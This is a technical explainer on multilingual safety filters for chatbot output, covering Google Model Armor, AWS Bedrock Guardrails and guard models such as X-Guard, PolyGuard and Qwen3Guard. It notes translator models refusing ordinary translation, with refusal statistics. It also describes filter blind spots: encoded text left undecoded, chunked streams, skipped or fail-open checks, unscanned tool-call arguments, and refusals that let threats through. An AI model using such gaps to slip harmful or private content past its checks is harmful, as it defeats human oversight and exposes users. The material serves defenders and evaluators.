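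How much these errors reduce recall depends on how badly the filter performs after a wrong label. Suppose a harm filter catches 80% of harmful answers when the language label is right and 20% when it's wrong. If the identifier is right for 95% of long answers but only 70% of short ones, the filter's recall is 77% on long answers (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%) and 62% on short ones.

These numbers are invented. Google gives no error rate for Model Armor's language detection, so a developer has to measure it on real traffic, with separate rates for short and mixed-language messages because an average dominated by long messages would hide their errors. Model Armor inspects each prompt and each answer on its own, so it can't use previous messages to guess the language of a short answer, as a chatbot often could.

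### Encoded text and personal data

According to Google Cloud, Model Armor doesn't decode or inspect content in Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphertext. A developer can first run the text through a decoder like the one in OpenAI Guardrails, then send Model Armor both the original and the decoded text.

Developers have to send files to Model Armor in Base64, and the service decodes them to read the text. It doesn't decode Base64 strings inside the document, though the file format requirement may give the impression that it does.

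The personal-data filter has a basic and an advanced mode. Basic mode detects card numbers, financial account numbers, passwords, and Google Cloud credentials and keys. In US regions it also detects Social Security numbers and the taxpayer numbers issued to people who can't get one. Google describes the basic types as limited and mainly meant for the US. They don't include names, phone numbers, email addresses or postal addresses, so an answer with someone's full contact details passes basic mode in any language, including English.

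Advanced mode uses Google's Sensitive Data Protection service, which detects many more types of data and can mask what it finds. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *model armor overview* says that the supported languages depend on the types the developer selects, so Model Armor has no single list of languages for personal data.

A filter may need surrounding words to recognize even a number with a fixed format. In *Model Armor Not Detecting PII When Sensitive Values Lack Context*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Model Armor masked a card number and an Aadhaar number (India's national ID) when each appeared in a phrase that identified it, but not when the numbers stood alone. This is one person's experience with one configuration. If the filter does depend on surrounding words, its results will vary with the language, as Presidio's do.

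### Skipped checks

Each Model Armor filter can process only a limited number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. In 2025, Google Cloud warned that detection became less accurate on longer texts but that the service returned no error. A developer therefore could not tell a clean answer from one the filter had only partly processed.

Since July 2025, Model Armor has had a separate result, SKIP_DETECTION, for texts that exceed a filter's length limit. If a harm filter finds something in such a text, it still returns MATCH_FOUND. If it finds nothing, it returns SKIP_DETECTION, because the unscanned part could still contain harmful content. The personal-data filter at first returned SKIP_DETECTION for every text over its limit. More recently, Google Cloud has described one rule for all filters, under which they report any match they find in an over-long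 text and otherwise return EXECUTION_SKIPPED.

In August 2026 Google raised the limit for the harm filters to 65,536 tokens, which it equates with 262,144 characters. Few chatbot answers are that long, but documents can be. Google's ratio of four characters per token is typical for English. Many models divide other scripts into more tokens, so a text in Burmese, for example, might reach the limit with far fewer characters.

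A skipped check can have other causes, including a server error or a missing permission, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* describes an overall result that is "Success" if all filters ran, "Partial" if some were skipped or failed, and "Failure" if all were skipped or failed. An application that looks only for matches treats a skipped check as a pass. To fail closed, it should deliver an answer only when the overall result is "Success" and no filter reports a match.

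Developers who use Model Armor through another Google product may not control what happens when it fails. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools, cites Google's documentation in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* to report that Vertex, Google's platform for running models, can skip the check and continue if Model Armor is unavailable or unreachable. Promptfoo concludes that a normal answer doesn't prove that any screening took place, and recommends tracking skipped checks in the logs.

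### Why streamed text is hard to check

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying each chunk of a few words as soon as the model writes it. Model Armor has been able to check streamed text since May 2026, and Google made the feature generally available on 10 July. In buffered mode, Model Armor collects all the chunks and checks them together. In real-time mode, it checks each chunk as it arrives, with no limit on the total length. Neither mode can mask personal data, so an application that streams its answers can only stop an answer that contains such data.

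A decoder often needs text from more than one chunk. If a chunk ends after the tenth character of bHVjaWEuZmVycmVyQGV4YW1wbGUuY29t, the Base64 string for lucia.ferrer@example.com, the first piece decodes to "lucia.f". The second piece starts in the middle of a four-character group, so it decodes to junk beginning with "W'&W$", and neither decoded piece contains an email address.

Translation has a similar problem, because the word that decides the meaning may come last. The German "Ich bringe dich hin" means "I'll take you there", but "Ich bringe dich um" means "I'll kill you". A translator can't tell them apart from the first three words. If "um" then arrives in a separate chunk, it isn't recognizable as a threat by itself either. Even its language is unclear, because it could be a German preposition, the Portuguese word for "a" or an English speaker hesitating.

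Model Armor may join short chunks before checking them. In a real-time mode example in Google Cloud's *Higienizar comandos e respostas*, the Portuguese version of its guide, the program sends a sentence in two chunks, but the result shows the whole sentence as one processed chunk. Google doesn't explain when Model Armor would join chunks or up to what length.

Waiting for the whole answer avoids all this but is slower. Bifrost, a gateway that passes messages between applications and models, collects the entire answer before sending it to Model Armor, so the user sees nothing until the model has finished and the check is complete. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes another gateway, which holds part of the stream in a buffer and ends the answer if Model Armor finds something unsafe. A larger buffer gives the filter more context but delays the text longer, and text that has left the buffer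 may already be on the user's screen.

A program could also vary how much it holds back. It could release ordinary text one sentence at a time, which would keep "um" together with its verb. When a run of characters looks like an encoding, the program could hold the text until the run ends. It would also need to check each new sentence together with the end of the previous one, in case a phone number or a threat spans both. This is more work than either of Google's modes, but it would let users read most of an answer while the model is still generating it.

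### Bedrock's languages, filter by filter

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service from AWS for using language models, and Guardrails is its filtering component. Content filters look for harmful material, word filters for particular words, and sensitive information filters for personal data. Operators can also set denied topics, which are subjects they describe in a sentence or two and want the model to avoid.

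AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists languages under two levels of support. "Optimized and supported" means AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for the language. "Supported" means it has tested but not tuned them.

| Filter | Optimized and supported | Supported | Total | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters, Standard tier | 17 | 67 | 84 | supported |
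| Denied topics, Standard tier | 17 | 83 | 100 | supported |
| Content filters and denied topics, Classic tier | 3 | 0 | 3 | not listed |
| Word filters | 0 | 3 | 3 | not listed |
| Personal data | 17 | 0 | 17 | not listed |

The totals count entries, not distinct languages, so Russian counts twice, once in Cyrillic and once in Latin letters. Hindi in Latin letters, which is common in text messages, is on the list for denied topics but not on the one for content filters.

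Guardrails supports personal data detection in the same 17 languages for which AWS has tuned its content filters: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish and Vietnamese. AWS has also tested the harm filter in Turkish, Ukrainian, Urdu and dozens of other languages, but gives no such assurance for detecting names and addresses in them. It warns that Guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported".

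The long language lists apply only to the Standard tier. Classic covers English, French and Spanish, and operators using it have to switch to get the rest. AWS requires them to turn on cross-Region inference when they switch (*Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*), so it may process text in a different region from the one they chose. Google's restriction works in a similar way, so customers of either company who want the widest choice of languages may have to let their text leave their chosen region.

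Bedrock can block an answer that contains personal data or, unlike OpenAI Guardrails, mask the data. For example, it can replace a name with {NAME} and deliver the rest of the answer. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes 31 built-in types, including names, ages, phone numbers and licence plates. The built-in types cover national ID, tax and health numbers only from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In a Korean answer, the filter can look for names, but the operator has to write a pattern to find Korean ID numbers.

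AWS advises developers to give the filter enough context rather than single words or short phrases, because the same digits can be a user ID in one sentence and something else in another. This is another reason not to check streamed text a few words at a time. Masking applies only to the text that passes between the user and the model. The diagnostic trace that Bedrock returns to the application still contains each original value, so an application that stores its traces also stores the data that was masked.

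### Personal data in tool calls

Models that act as agents also write instructions for other programs. To save a note, for example, a model writes a tool call whose arguments are the file name and the text to save, and the application carries it out. These arguments are part of the model's output, like a chat message, but the user may never see them.

Bedrock's personal-data filter doesn't check the inputs a model passes to tools. In an example from AWS, a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, and the address stays unmasked. The filter also doesn't check the results that tools return to the model or the developer's descriptions of the tools. It can still detect personal data from a tool's result if the model repeats that data in its reply to the user. But if the model copies the result into another tool call, such as one that posts to a public website, the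 filter never checks it.

A developer can scan the arguments before the application runs the tool. The arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format in which any character can also appear as a numeric code. For example, "Lucía" may be stored as "Luc\u00eda", so the text should be decoded before it goes to a name detector. Masking often doesn't work at this stage, because a tool can't send a message to {EMAIL}. The application has to decide whether that tool may receive that address and, if not, stop the call or ask a person.

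### A Swahili answer with a name and a phone number

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives this answer, in which both the person and the number are invented:

> Daktari wako ni Amina Juma. Mpigie simu kwa nambari 0700 000 000.

In English, the answer reads, "Your doctor is Amina Juma. Call her on 0700 000 000." The operator wants to mask the name and the number. The answer isn't harmful, so the harm filters should let it pass.

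| Filter | Coverage according to the company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, harm | Swahili is not among the nine tested languages | no match, which is correct |
| Model Armor, personal data, basic mode | no type for names or phone numbers | misses both |
| Model Armor, personal data, advanced mode | languages depend on the types selected | uncertain for both |
| Bedrock, content filters, Standard tier | Swahili tested, not tuned | no match, which is correct |
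| Bedrock, denied topics, Standard tier | Swahili tested, not tuned | no match unless the operator has banned the subject |
| Bedrock, word filters | English, French and Spanish only | no match |
| Bedrock, personal data | types for names and phone numbers, but not in Swahili | uncertain for both |
| Bedrock, the operator's own pattern | any text that fits the pattern | finds the number |

The phone number is the easier of the two. The operator can add a pattern to Bedrock for Kenyan mobile numbers, which begin with 07 or 01 and have ten digits, often with spaces between them. The pattern would still miss the number if the model wrote the digits out as words.

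No pattern will find the name "Amina Juma". Bedrock's filter might, since it can detect names in other languages that use Latin letters, but AWS doesn't promise this. Translating the answer into English first could lose the name, because "amina" is also the Swahili word for "amen" and "juma" means "week". The operator needs either a name detector tested on Swahili or a list of the clinic's staff to compare each answer with.

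If the answer were a threat, Bedrock would have the advantage because AWS has tested its harm filter in Swahili, while Google says only that its filter may work in that language. Neither company documents how many threats its filter would catch.

### What "tested" leaves open

Microsoft has specifically trained and tested the models behind its cloud filter, Azure AI Content Safety, in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Google's nine languages are these eight plus Korean. Like Google, Microsoft expects the service to work in other languages with varying quality, and tells customers to do their own testing.

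The length of their language lists is a poor basis for ranking the three services. AWS lists 84 entries for harmful content, but 67 of them are for languages or scripts in which it has only tested its models. It doesn't state how many examples it used, who wrote them or what score a language needed to get on the list. Google and Microsoft list fewer languages, and may have tested them more or less thoroughly than AWS did. None of the three gives recall or a false-positive rate for any language in its language documentation, so the lists don't show how well the filters work, only the languages in which each company accepts some responsibility for its filter.

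An operator can measure a filter's recall in a given language, but a small test leaves a wide margin of error. If a filter catches 40 of 50 harmful Swahili answers, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The test set should contain answers that Swahili speakers wrote or checked, because translated English examples may overstate the recall of a filter that itself works through translation. It should also include harmless answers, to measure false alarms.

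Test results also go out of date when Google replaces a filter version. Google now offers several versions of Model Armor's filters, and on 18 September 2026 it moved customers on its "Stable" setting to version 3 in most regions. Versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December in most regions. An operator in those regions who tested Swahili on version 1 has to run the test again on its replacement.

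## Meta's comparison of translating first and classifying directly

Model Armor appears to translate non-English text into English before classifying it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper by researchers from Meta and two universities, uses public data to compare this method with classifying the original text directly. The paper covers toxicity, which here includes insults, abuse and hate speech.

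The researchers considered a moderator who has no labelled examples in the language they need to moderate, and so can't train a new classifier for it. The moderator can either use an existing classifier that reads the language but was trained on different material, or translate the text into English and use an English classifier.

### Seventeen languages and three conditions

The test data came from ten public datasets with about 127,000 texts in 17 languages, including social media posts and comments from Wikimedia discussion pages. The researchers excluded any dataset with machine-made texts or labels, so people wrote all the texts and labelled them as toxic or not. The number of texts ranged from 500 in Hebrew to 21,000 in Portuguese.

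The researchers built 27 pipelines from five translation systems and nine classifiers. Eight of the classifiers are small language models, such as BERT, fine-tuned to score toxicity. The ninth is a general language model prompted to judge the text. The translation systems are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama fine-tuned for translation, and NLLB, a translation-only model from Meta that covers 200 languages.

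The study compares three conditions. In the same-source condition, a classifier scores the original text after being trained on data from the same source. For example, it is trained and tested on French social media posts. In the other-source condition, the classifier also scores the original text but was trained on data from a different source, so it might be trained on French posts and tested on French video comments. In the translation condition, a translator converts the text into English and an English classifier scores the translation.

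The researchers reported the AUC of the best pipeline for each language and condition:

| Language | Same source | Other source | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | none | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
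| Ukrainian | none | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | none | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Thai | none | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Telugu | none | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | none | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Malayalam | none | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Hebrew | none | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | none | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | none | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Translation beat the other-source classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. Some of the gains were large, such as from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian.

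The bottom six rows need more caution because every score there is below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Four of translation's 13 wins (Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Tamil) come from this group, but neither method would make a useful filter in those languages. Five of the six languages also share one dataset of comments in Indian languages, so the low scores may be partly due to the data or its labels. Both methods did better than chance in only ten languages. Translation won in nine of these, a higher share than in the full table, and lost only in Arabic.

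Translating first beat same-source classifiers in three of seven languages, Amharic, Turkish and German, though by only 0.01 in German. It roughly tied with them in French and Italian, and fell well behind only in Russian. Someone who already has a good classifier for the kind of text they moderate therefore has little reason to replace it, but most languages don't have one.

### Where translation helps most

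Picking the best pipeline for each language probably favours translation, because five translators and four classifiers that read English give 20 combinations to choose from, whereas Kannada had only one direct classifier. The highest of 20 scores on the test data is partly luck, and a moderator without labelled data couldn't know which combination to pick. The researchers also compared the two approaches using the same multilingual classifier on the original and the translation. Translation scored higher in 12 of 16 languages, although they still chose the best translator each time.

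To find out what the gain depends on, they kept both classifiers the same and compared the change in AUC with the amount of web text available in each language, which ranged from about 280,000 documents in Amharic to 605 million in Russian. The gain was larger in languages with more text, whichever of the four original translators they used. It also increased with translation quality, which they estimated with an automatic scoring model. Both factors affected NLLB's results more than those of the general language models.

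This suggests that translation may not make up for missing data. The languages with the fewest direct detectors also tend to have the weakest translators, and the researchers acknowledge that the method could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. Amharic is an exception, with the least text and the highest score. However, each language has only one dataset, so a high score may reflect an easy set of texts.

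Translation can also remove toxicity. *DetoxLLM* (2024) used NLLB to translate toxic English texts into eight languages and back, and a classifier then gave the resulting texts low toxicity scores for all eight languages. Each text went through two translations, so the experiment can't show how much of the toxicity was lost in the translation back into English.

### When the translator refuses

Developers train general language models not to produce hateful or dangerous text, and this training may also make a model refuse to translate such text. For example, if a chatbot writes a violent threat in Thai and the filter asks Llama to translate it, Llama might return a refusal in English instead. The English classifier would score the refusal as non-toxic, and the filter would deliver the threat. This failure would be most common for the most harmful answers if those are the ones Llama refuses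 most often.

Meta's researchers counted refusals with Minos, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is a refusal. To keep false alarms low, they counted only outputs scored above 0.95. People then checked a sample of the flagged outputs, at least ten from each dataset. All the checked outputs in Thai and German were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. (The paper's text describes the Ukrainian result as perfect, but its table gives 70%.) The Arabic refusal rate is therefore probably much too high. Because people checked only flagged outputs, we don't know how many refusals Minos missed.

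Fine-tuning Llama on TowerBlocks, a collection that includes many translation examples, reduced refusals in every language. The fine-tuned version translated every text in the hand-checked sample.

AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with a lot of web text, but detection got worse in some low-resource languages. The paper doesn't establish why. The refusals may have been helping. If Llama mostly refuses toxic texts, and the English classifier scores a refusal that mentions hate speech higher than an ordinary translation, refusals help separate toxic texts from harmless ones. Fine-tuning would replace that signal with a poor translation.

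An operator could treat every refusal as a warning, but harmless text causes refusals too. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of a standard set of test sentences, and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The untranslated sentences all touched on subjects such as drugs, sex or explosives. One model translated a sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but not into Czech. A filter that blocked all text the translator refused would therefore stop some ordinary news reports.

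Refusal rates also vary widely with the material. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a related task, in which models had to rewrite hateful English text politely. Mixtral refused 3.7% of one dataset and 32.5% of another, which named social groups far more often. An operator can't assume that a rate measured on insults will hold for threats or racist jokes.

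Conventional translation services rarely refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used a guard model to find the unsafe texts in the training data to be translated, and sent those to Google's translation service. An output filter can't sort texts this way, because it needs the translations to find out which texts are unsafe. But it can check each translation for a refusal and try a conventional service when it finds one. If that also fails, the filter can withhold the answer.

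### A language model as judge

The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to label texts as toxic or not, once in the original language and once in Llama's own English translation. They compared both results with those of toxic-bert, a small English classifier, on the same translations. Llama gave labels without scores, so they used accuracy here instead of AUC.

Translating first improved the judge's accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. The small classifier did even better, outperforming the judge in six of the seven. Across all 17 languages, the differences were slight. These results are weaker evidence than the AUC scores because accuracy can hide low recall.

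These results also come from one small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, and larger models handle languages more evenly. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated users' requests to agents, only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall. A moderator with access to a leading model from 2026 should run the comparison again before choosing a BERT classifier over it.

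### From people's comments to model answers

The study didn't test model answers, which differ from online comments in ways that could change the results in either direction. Comments are full of slang, misspellings and mixed languages, while chatbots usually write standard prose unless a user asks for something else. Dan and colleagues warn that translation tends to shift the meaning of dialect and mixed-language text, so chatbot answers may be easier to translate.

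The study provides good evidence about hate speech and abuse but much less about dangerous instructions, and it doesn't cover personal data. Polite instructions for making a weapon contain no insults or slurs, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass them in any language, including English.

The ten datasets also use different definitions of toxicity, so the researchers present their findings as general trends and advise against relying on the result for any one language. None of the classifiers was trained on translated text, and one that was might do better. The AUC scores don't measure the recall a filter would reach at a fixed threshold.

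Both methods have improved since. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta project that can translate from more than 1,600 languages and includes OmniTOX, a toxicity detector that works on the original text. OmniTOX has a mean AUC of 0.86 over 30 languages, 0.06 higher than Meta's previous detector. It is intended to cover 1,600 languages, but most of them have no published score.

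Direct detection still has large gaps. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, even the more capable of five open systems performed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. *PolyGuard* (2025) combines the two approaches by translating the training data, so that the guard can classify text in its original language when deployed.

### X-Guard: a filter that translates first

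*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a complete translate-then-classify filter for prompts and answers in 132 languages. The filter splits a message into sentences or short chunks, identifies the language of each, and joins neighbouring chunks in the same language into blocks. English text goes straight to a guard model with 3 billion parameters. Other text goes through a translator first, one block at a time if the message mixes languages. The guard model then writes a short assessment, labels the text safe or unsafe, and gives a category of harm if it is unsafe.

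The translator is based on mBART-50, an older model that could translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that its training data contained little harmful text. They used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 model responses into 132 languages, then fine-tuned mBART on a million of the resulting pairs. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 40 for languages it already supported. For the new languages, it rose from 4 to 19, which is still low.

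Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 responses from a language model without safety training, translated into all 132 languages. X-Guard labelled 97.2% of the English versions correctly, but only 70.4% across all the languages. The guard model was the same throughout, so the loss comes from the steps around it. They traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

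They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta that reads the original text and supports eight languages:

| Language | X-Guard, accuracy | Llama Guard 3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
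| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard's weakest results are in French and Spanish, two of the languages with the most text for training a translator. This suggests a problem with this particular translator, which was trained on 132 languages with limited data. A stronger translator might well reverse the result.

The comparison also gives X-Guard an advantage. Five automatic judges labeled the texts, and a text counted as unsafe if at least two labeled it unsafe. X-Guard had been trained on labels from the same judges, so it had learned to match their labels, while Llama Guard had not. Nobody checked the labels against human opinion.

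In one of the paper's examples, the guard reaches the right verdict from a bad translation. The original message is a request in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, for instructions on burning down a village office. The translator rendered the village as the Gaza Strip and the burning as damage to a building's foundations. The guard still classified the text as unsafe because the translation kept the intent to damage a building. Without that phrase, the guard would have received only a remark about Gaza and a plan to relocate an office.

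On 100 prompts that mixed questions in different languages, half of which hid a harmful question between harmless ones, X-Guard reached 83% accuracy and Llama Guard 62%. Translating each block of text separately may have helped X-Guard, though the comparison doesn't isolate that step.

### What a second scan adds

The success rates of the steps in a chain multiply. Suppose a filter gets a usable translation for 95% of harmful answers, and its English classifier catches 80% of those. If the filter misses every answer without a usable translation, its recall is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Even a perfect classifier couldn't raise recall above 0.95, because the other 5% of harmful answers never reach it in usable form.

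A direct scan of the original text can catch some of what the chain misses. Suppose the direct scan's recall is 0.60, and the filter blocks an answer if either scan flags it. Out of 1,000 harmful answers, the chain misses 240. If the two scans' misses are independent, the direct scan catches 60% of these, or 144, and total recall rises to 0.904.

False alarms add up as well. If the chain wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and the direct scan 4%, both pass 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.1% of them, so the combined false-positive rate is 6.9%. An operator can combine the scans in other ways:

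| Set-up | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation chain alone | 0.76 | 3.0% |
| Direct scan alone | 0.60 | 4.0% |
| Direct scan only when translation fails | 0.79 | 3.2% |
| Block if either scan flags | 0.904 | 6.9% |
| Block only if both scans flag | 0.456 | 0.1% |

The third row is based on the assumptions that the filter can detect a failed translation and that translation also fails for 5% of harmless answers. The gain is smaller, with very little downside.

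The right choice depends on how common harmful answers are. Among 100,000 answers of which 1% are harmful, adding the direct scan to every answer would catch 144 more harmful ones and block about 3,800 more harmless ones, or roughly 27 extra false alarms for each extra catch. A service that only logs its findings could accept that rate, but one that withholds answers from paying customers probably couldn't.

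The 0.904 figure is probably too high, because the two scans tend to have trouble with the same texts. New slang, local insults and unusual spellings can cause errors in both the translator and the direct classifier, and both have learned from little data in low-resource languages. Both classifiers in the fixed pair from *Translate, then Detect* were also trained on comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, so they may miss the same kinds of toxicity. Using one model to translate and classify adds another link between the scans' errors, as in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), where each model classified its own translations of Urdu posts. Refusals, however, affect only the translation chain, so a direct scan can make up for them.

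Research on language models in general supports the same warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are generally accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that a judging panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

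If we don't assume that the chain and the direct scan err independently, their combined recall could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.00. It is 0.76 if the direct scan catches only answers that the chain already catches, and 1.00 if it catches everything the chain misses. The combined false-positive rate could be anywhere from 4% to 7%. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds.

Suppose instead that the direct scan still catches 600 of the 1,000 harmful answers, but only 60 of the 240 that the chain missed. Total recall is then 0.82, and the second scan adds 6 percentage points rather than the 14 it would add if the two scans' misses were independent.

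To find the real figure, an operator has to run both scans on the same labelled answers in each language and count the harmful ones that both miss. In a test with 500 harmful answers, both scans would miss about 48 if their misses were independent. If both missed 120, the direct scan would catch no additional harmful answers and would only add false alarms.

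## PolyGuard and later guard models that read many languages directly

Developers can translate a guard model's training data once instead of translating every answer it checks. They translate English examples of harmful and harmless text into other languages and train the guard on the results. The guard can then check a Thai or Polish answer in its original language. This removes the run-time translator that Meta's researchers studied, along with its delays and refusals, but any translation mistakes become part of the guard's training data.

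PolyGuard, from 2025, is a guard model that reads 17 languages directly. Later developers have covered more languages, added examples from particular cultures, or started from national laws. Most of their models still depend on translation somewhere in training.

### How PolyGuard's developers built 1.91 million examples

Each training example in *PolyGuard* pairs a user's request with a model's answer. About 1.47 million pairs are original or translated examples from WildGuardMix, an English dataset of chatbot exchanges. The other 430,000 are real conversations in many languages from two public collections.

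The developers used TowerInstruct, an open translation model, for nine languages and NLLB for the other seven, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Their program cut long texts into chunks, translated each chunk separately and joined the results, so the translator couldn't use one chunk to work out what "it" referred to in the next.

For the translated data, the developers labelled only the English originals and copied each label to all the translations. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each assigned categories of harm, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, chose the label when they differed. The larger model tended to find harm, so the final labels contain more violations than either of the first two models found alone. Only GPT-4o labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly outside English.

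### What a bad translation teaches the guard

Copying a label works only if the translation preserves the harmful meaning. Suppose the translator turns "I'll burn your house down" into a Thai sentence about heating a house. The sentence keeps its "harmful" label, so the guard learns to flag harmless text. With translate-then-classify, the same error would make the verdict on one answer unreliable. In training it is one example among many, and random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent error, such as always softening a particular insult, would affect every later verdict that depends on that word.

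For *PolyGuard*, people checked 50 translated texts in each language. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100, from 76 in Japanese to 85 in Hindi. The checkers also labelled each English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The majority label for the English text nearly always matched the one for its translation, though less often in Japanese. However, a sample of 50 would more likely than not miss an error that affects one text in a hundred.

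GPT-4o also graded trial translations of 1,725 exchanges, and the answers came out much worse than the requests:

| TowerInstruct's translations into | Requests entirely correct | Answers entirely correct | Answers badly translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| Spanish | 80% | 34% | 5% |
| French | 87% | 28% | 5% |

Most of the remaining answers had a few errors. The difference probably reflects length, since a longer answer gives a translator more chances to make mistakes. This is a problem for an output filter, because it has to judge the answers.

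Removing the worst translations didn't reliably help. The PolyGuard version based on the Qwen2.5 language model got worse on most tests, while the one based on Ministral improved. The developers suggest that clumsy translations resemble the messy text in toxicity datasets. They ran each evaluation only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Separate verdicts on the request and the answer

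PolyGuard gives five outputs: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, which categories each one violates, and whether the answer is a refusal. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot declines, the request is harmful but the answer is not, so an output filter should let the answer through. A guard that gives a single verdict for the whole exchange might block the refusal.

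Answers are also harder to judge than requests. On the test set in *PolyGuard*, the Qwen-based version reached an F1 of 0.87 for harmful requests, 0.84 for refusals and 0.74 for harmful answers.

The developers didn't break the answer results down by language, but a rival team did. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team and compares them with PolyGuard on the same translated answers. These are the F1 scores, with Qwen3Guard in its stricter setting:

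| Language | PolyGuard, 7B | Qwen3Guard, 4B | Qwen3Guard Stream, 4B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Korean | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Italian | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| French | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Japanese | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spanish | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
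| Russian | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Eight others, average | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

PolyGuard's scores differ by only 0.08 between its best and worst listed languages. That is encouraging, but the test conditions are favourable. The 29,000 samples are 1,725 English exchanges, each in 17 language versions. GPT-4o translated them, then critiqued and revised its translations, so the text is probably cleaner than much of what a filter has to check.

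In an experiment in *PolyGuard*, the better choice of training data depended on the test. The Qwen-based version had an average F1 of 0.85 on the translated test when trained only on translated data, and 0.65 when trained only on real conversations. On a collection of eight other safety and toxicity datasets, training only on real conversations gave slightly higher average recall, 0.82 compared with 0.80. The finished guard uses both kinds of data.

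PolyGuard's recall on human-written text can still be low. It caught 46% of the toxic tweets in a Thai dataset, although Thai is one of its 17 languages. Tweets don't represent chatbot answers well, but a translated benchmark alone wouldn't have revealed this low recall. PolyGuard's F1 on a set of harmful requests also fell from 0.94 in English to 0.89 when the same requests switched between languages.

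### Qwen3Guard's 119 languages

The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese and English make up 49% of the model's 1.19 million training examples, eleven other named languages make up 47%, and the rest make up less than 6%. The team produced much of the multilingual data by translating examples into 15 more languages with its own translation model, then checked the results with a language model and reviewed a sample by hand.

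For roughly a hundred languages, then, the guard probably relies on the general language ability of its base model, Qwen3, rather than on safety examples in those languages. This can work because a model that can read Swahili may recognise a Swahili threat after training on English ones. But the team tested how well the guard classifies answers in only 17 languages, and requests in about 40. The guard may be able to read all 119 languages, but there is no recall or false-positive rate for most of them.

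Qwen3Guard has a category for the unauthorised disclosure of personal data, such as an address or a medical record. It labels the whole answer and doesn't mark where the data appears, so an operator could use it to block the answer but not to mask the data.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for text that some operators would allow and others wouldn't. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe training examples made the guard more lenient towards borderline text. They therefore trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and applied the new label wherever the models disagreed. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

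### Checking an answer as the model writes it

The Stream version of Qwen3Guard labels an answer safe, controversial or unsafe after every token. A small classifier on top of the language model uses the model's internal state to choose the label. That state includes information from earlier words, so the guard can classify the last word of "Ich bringe dich um" together with the first three. To avoid flagging an answer over a single odd token, it waits for two bad tokens in a row.

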